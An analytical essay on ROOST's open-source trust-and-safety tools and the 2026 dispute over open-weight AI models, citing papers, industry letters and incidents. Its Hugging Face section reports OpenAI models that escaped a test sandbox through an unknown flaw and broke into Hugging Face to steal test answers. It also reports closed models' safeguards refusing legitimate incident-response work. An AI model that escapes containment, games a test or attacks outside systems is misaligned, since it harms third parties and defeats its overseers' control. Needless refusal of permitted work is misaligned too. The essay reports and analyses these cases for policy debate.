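ROOST's answer is less convincing for gpt-oss-safeguard. An abuser can download the same model, guess the policy or copy a published one, and reword a message in private until the model allows it. A company that runs a closed filter can notice thousands of odd attempts and block the account. An open classifier for new child abuse images, which many of ROOST's users want, would carry the same risk with much higher stakes. A service can reduce the risk by combining the model with private signals, such as the age of an account,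 but then part of the protection comes from information the service keeps private.

### Shared flaws and corporate funders

A flaw in shared software can also affect every product that uses it. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, gives the example of Log4j, a free logging program that developers had built into a vast number of products. In 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over a server by getting it to log specially written text. A handful of volunteers maintained the program, and the companies using it had to find and update their copies. Khan thinks the case shows how much can depend on a few developers, and why it helps to have many contributors when something breaks.

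The warning applies closely to ROOST. Coop and Osprey handle abuse reports, private messages and internet addresses, so a serious flaw could expose sensitive data at many services at once. ROOST requires code review and has paid staff, which Log4j lacked. But each service runs its own copy and must install any fix itself, and the small teams that ROOST most wants to help are likely to be the slowest to do so. Khan also doubted that these teams would have the expertise to adapt the tools. In the February talk, a ROOST speaker conceded that Osprey could be "a little overwhelming" for a new team with little to investigate.

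Other early critics were suspicious of ROOST's funding. *Roost Must Prove Itself Good. That's a Reasonable Request*, a blog post from the week of the launch, argues that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord had poor records on moderation and could use ROOST to improve their reputations or excuse failures they could afford to fix. Its author asks why such rich companies needed charitable money and suggests spending it on small communities or well-paid human moderators instead, but acknowledges that ROOST might still prove itself.

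François wrote in the launch letter that ROOST was "not a corporate membership organization", and its founding partners do include foundations. Still, the letter omits how much each partner gave, and it names Roblox as a co-chair of the technical advisory committee. ROOST's board chair wrote about the organisation's first year on Discord's blog, referring to Discord as "we". Discord therefore funds ROOST, supplies it with code, uses the resulting tools and takes part in its governance. In 2026 the board gained three members, including Maria Ressa, François's colleague at Columbia.

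ROOST has released working software, which settles the doubt about whether it would produce anything useful. The software's licence also limits what a funder could do, since anyone may copy Osprey and continue developing it without ROOST. Funders could still influence what ROOST builds next, and their reputations improve whether or not their own platforms become safer.

### What open tools imply for open weights

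François presents ROOST as part of the same effort as the 2023 letter, and open weights did make one useful safety tool possible, gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning one of its general open-weight models, and a service can run it on private messages without sending them to another company. But Osprey and Coop are ordinary software with no model weights of their own, and they work just as well on a service built around a closed model. Their success therefore supports the case for open-source software, which few opponents of open-weight release had questioned.

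The tools also protect only the services that install them, and a fraudster running a model on a private computer has no reason to install them. Osprey might still catch the fraudster's messages on Bluesky, but it could not stop the model from giving harmful help in private, such as advice on making a weapon.

ROOST praises gpt-oss-safeguard in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a shared resource "that can never be withdrawn". This is a clear advantage for a filter, because no buyer can cut off its users the way Twitter cut off Smyte's customers. But it also means that nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

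## Misuse of open-weight models and the dispute of 2026

The second Columbia meeting left skilled attackers to a separate discussion, and ROOST's tools protect only the services that install them. Critics of open release worry most about the people neither effort covers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, monitor their use, or stop users from removing the safeguards trained into them. It therefore has to judge the risk correctly before release, whereas the developer of a closed model can still act after a failure.

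### The case for holding back the strongest models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI published a month before the 2023 letter. The Columbia authors cite them as opponents. Seger and colleagues grant that openness allows outside oversight, speeds up progress and spreads control over AI. They argue only that, for some highly capable models they expected in the near future, the risks of open release may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, in which case developers should not publish the weights, "at least not initially".

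This position is narrower than its opponents sometimes suggest. It does not restrict most models, and it allows the rest to be released later. It is even compatible with the 2023 letter. The two sides disagree about how to treat a model whose dangers nobody yet understands.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer. They propose tiers of access, with open release only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. They don't trust licences to prevent misuse, because Meta's licence banned military use and its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. They also point out that one company can publish, with minimal testing, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and standard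 tests often miss the change.

Özcan and colleagues admit that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but reject this as evidence of safety. They are partly right, because the record is some evidence about models that people have used for years but very little about stronger ones. Their own standard of "demonstrated safety" is also hard to apply, since a developer can test a model against the threats it has thought of but can't show that no one will find another. A strict reading of the standard would block every release, while a loose one would make the test a formality. Any rule would also have to reach developers abroad. The *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the same think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, describes an open-weight field dominated by Chinese models, with thousands of versions in circulation that have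 no safeguards left.

Stephen Casper, who researches AI safeguards, assumes that powerful open models are inevitable. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he argued that methods already exist to meaningfully reduce their risks, and that 2026 would probably be a very big year for both the models and the risks. He wants safeguards that "run deep", meaning that they survive attempts to remove them.

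One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information, whereas filtering the data keeps the model from learning it. Casper co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which tested this technique. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, such filtering has lowered models' scores on tests of harmful chemical and biological capability without damaging unrelated abilities. The company, which publishes weights itself, regards the question of how well filtering works as unresolved, because a capable model might work out what the developer removed. A user could also supply the missing documents. The technique seems best suited to biology, where much of the knowledge consists of particular experimental findings. It is harder to see what a developer would filter out to prevent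 hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

### What the available evidence measures

Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the most advanced closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that estimate is right, defenders have at most two years, and perhaps only half a year, to prepare before anyone can download an ability that a company now keeps behind filters and account checks.

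However, the estimate describes only capability, which isn't enough to predict how much harm people will do with a model. It also doesn't measure marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds to what people could do anyway. By the time an open model catches up with a closed one, criminals may already have had months of illicit access to the closed model.

Reports of actual attacks come closer to measuring harm. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, in which an AI agent did the extortionist's work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Sysdig soon found a new version that targeted trained AI models on corporate networks. Such models are expensive to replace and may not be backed up.

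This is real misuse of AI, but it is evidence about open weights only if the agent ran on an open model. Even then, estimating marginal risk requires knowing what the attackers would have done without open models. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in a month, 400 of them with open models. If they would have carried out 300 of those 400 with closed models had open ones never existed, open release added 100 attacks. If they would have carried out only 50, it added 350. The count of attacks is the same in both cases, and it leaves out any attacks that defenders stopped using open models.

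Older research did make such comparisons, though not for today's models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* describes a study that examined what people could learn about biological weapons from a language model and warned that publishing weights could lead to mass harm, but did not compare the model with the internet. When RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only a web connection. Those results revealed a flaw in the earlier study's reasoning, but they don't show that models several generations stronger are safe.

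Thinking Machines ran the most direct recent test before publishing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It evaluated the models itself, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions matter most here because they show what an attacker would have after removing the safeguards. They did no better on dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking tasks than open models already available to download, and the company concluded that its release was unlikely to add material risk.

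The conclusion is reasonable for these two models, which the company doesn't claim are among the strongest. But as a general rule, comparing new models with existing open ones has a weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If each of ten successive models is only 5% more capable than the one before, no single release looks significant, yet the tenth is 63% more capable than the model that preceded the first. The comparison also gives no reason to think that the first open model to go well beyond all the others would be safe. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

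### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a case emerged that both sides of the argument could use. OpenAI (2026) was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, could break into computer systems. To find the limit of what the models could do, OpenAI made them less likely to refuse such tasks and ran them without the filters that its public products use.

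The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages and used it to get out of the environment. They inferred that the answers to the test might be at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, so they broke into it and took the answers from its production database. No person had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI attributes the break-in to their extreme focus on passing the test.

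Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the defence. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort alarms flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events, and turned to leading closed models for help. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on their own servers. It let them finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, and they did not have to send stolen credentials outside the company.

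According to this first-hand account, the closed models failed because of their providers' rules, and nothing in it suggests that they lacked the ability. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a later summary, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. A security specialist at Suzu Labs told SC Media about hitting "the same wall" and staying with an older Claude model because of it.

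The distinction matters for policy because, if the rules were the obstacle, a provider could remove it by approving defenders in advance, without publishing any weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran such programmes for their most capable cybersecurity models, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. But advance approval doesn't help a company that never thought to apply, and the provider can still refuse. It also doesn't keep sensitive records in-house. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but the advantage he describes is real. Hugging Face nevertheless wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

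The incident is poor evidence about the misuse of open weights, since the attacking models were closed and their own developer had turned off their safeguards. But it weakens the assumption that closed models are under control, because a company that can monitor its models may still not notice what they are doing. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised only on 20 July that it had caused the breach at Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

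Critics of open release can draw on the same facts. The attack showed some of what a strong model can do with its refusals weakened and its filters off, and any attacker can put an equally capable open model in that condition. If open models still trail closed ones by the 5 to 22 months that Epoch AI found in 2024, such a model should arrive between December 2026 and May 2028. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it also deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, which nobody could have done if the weights had been published.

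### The industry letter and Columbia's response

Fortune (2026) reported that a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter to American policymakers on 24 July. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), had 35 corporate signatories at first. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270, including Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

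The companies did not mention the Hugging Face incident in the letter. Its more immediate causes seem to have been the release that month of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and talk in Washington of restricting Chinese models. Fortune described Nvidia's chief executive as using the letter to argue against a possible ban. Most of the letter concerns competition, lower costs and American leadership, whereas the 2023 letter emphasized public scrutiny.

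On safety, the companies made a more specific concession than the 2023 signatories had. They accepted that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The Hugging Face case supports the claim about defenders, but the letter has no data on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given release.

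The companies also asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This conflicts with Özcan and colleagues, who warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Waiting is often sensible for a closed product, because the developer can change it when the evidence arrives. But by the time an open-weight model has demonstrably caused harm, attackers already have copies that the developer can't change. Yet requiring proof of safety before every release would certainly burden many harmless models to prevent an uncertain harm from a few, which is why Seger and colleagues confined their argument to the most capable models.

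In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), answered the point about recall more directly. He argued that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people in the critics' scenarios "were never customers". He added that many developers of strong open models are beyond Washington's reach. The second argument is hard to rebut, because an American restriction would leave Chinese weights available. The first is overstated, because an attacker can also open an ordinary account with a closed service, and the provider can close it if it detects the misuse.

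Krikorian also remarks that one developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice line from the same open model, because the software around the model determines what it does. François's system-level argument rests on the same observation, and neither argument addresses scammers who write that software themselves.

Columbia's Institute of Global Politics responded with an unsigned page some weeks after the letter. The institute presents the incident as a reason for clearer terms and repeats its call for system-level assessment. It also treats the industry letter as a response to the breach, which the letter's text does not support. The sentence it quotes against "sweeping restrictions" is about distillation (training one model on another's outputs), not the release of weights. Most importantly, the institute doesn't explain how system-level assessment would restrain someone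 who runs a model alone.

The page describes François's role in the 2023 letter and the 2026 article but does not quote her on the events of July. Only organisations signed the industry letter, and neither ROOST nor Columbia is among them. François does not appear to have commented publicly on the letter or the breach. ROOST's blog for those months is about its tools and partnerships. ROOST had reasons to be tactful, since it lists both OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners, but its silence is not evidence of what François thinks.

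### François's answers when the attacker works in private

François's earlier work, spread over several texts with different co-authors, still contains a reply to the critics. The reply is to admit that people can abuse open models, examine what openness adds to existing risks, protect the whole system as well as the model, and give defenders better tools. The hardest case for this approach is an attacker who downloads a capable model, runs it on a private computer and removes every safeguard around it.

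| Protection | Who controls it | Effect on the private attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | The attacker | None, once removed |
| Content safety filter around the model | The attacker | None, unless the attacker installs one |
| Monitoring and account bans by a host | Nobody | None, as there is no host |
| Dangerous knowledge left out in training | The developer, before release | Partial |
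| Fraud checks, moderation rules and software updates at the target | The target | Works if the attack has to pass through them |

System-level safety can therefore still work in the target's systems, even though it fails in the attacker's. A fraudster still has to send a message through a platform or move money through a bank, and an intruder still needs a flaw that the target has not fixed. Hugging Face contained its intruder before anyone there knew which model was responsible. François's emphasis on equipping defenders is a serious answer to the use of open-weight models for fraud, spam and much of hacking.

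The answer is much weaker where the harm doesn't pass through a defended system, as when someone uses a private model for advice on a biological weapon. Neither François nor ROOST has built the remaining checks, such as suppliers' vetting of people who buy dangerous materials. Even for hacking, the answer depends on targets acting on what defenders learn, and a small clinic may leave a known flaw unfixed for months.

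Of François's answers, only measuring marginal risk could keep a dangerous model out of private hands altogether, because a developer can do it before releasing the weights. This would work only if testers examine the model with its safeguards removed and someone is willing to act on a bad result. Her co-authored papers favour careful assessment but don't specify how much added risk should lead a developer to withhold the weights.

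Staged release would be one way to act on it. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted defenders early access, then opening a monitored service to the public, and publishing weights only if the evidence from those stages supports it. Basdevant, François and colleagues described a similar arrangement in 2024, and it is consistent with Seger and colleagues' qualifier "at least not initially". Defenders could use the interval to find and repair flaws while the developer could still halt the release. A single developer can't guarantee that interval, though, because a competitor could publish an equally capable model in the meantime and end the defenders' head start.
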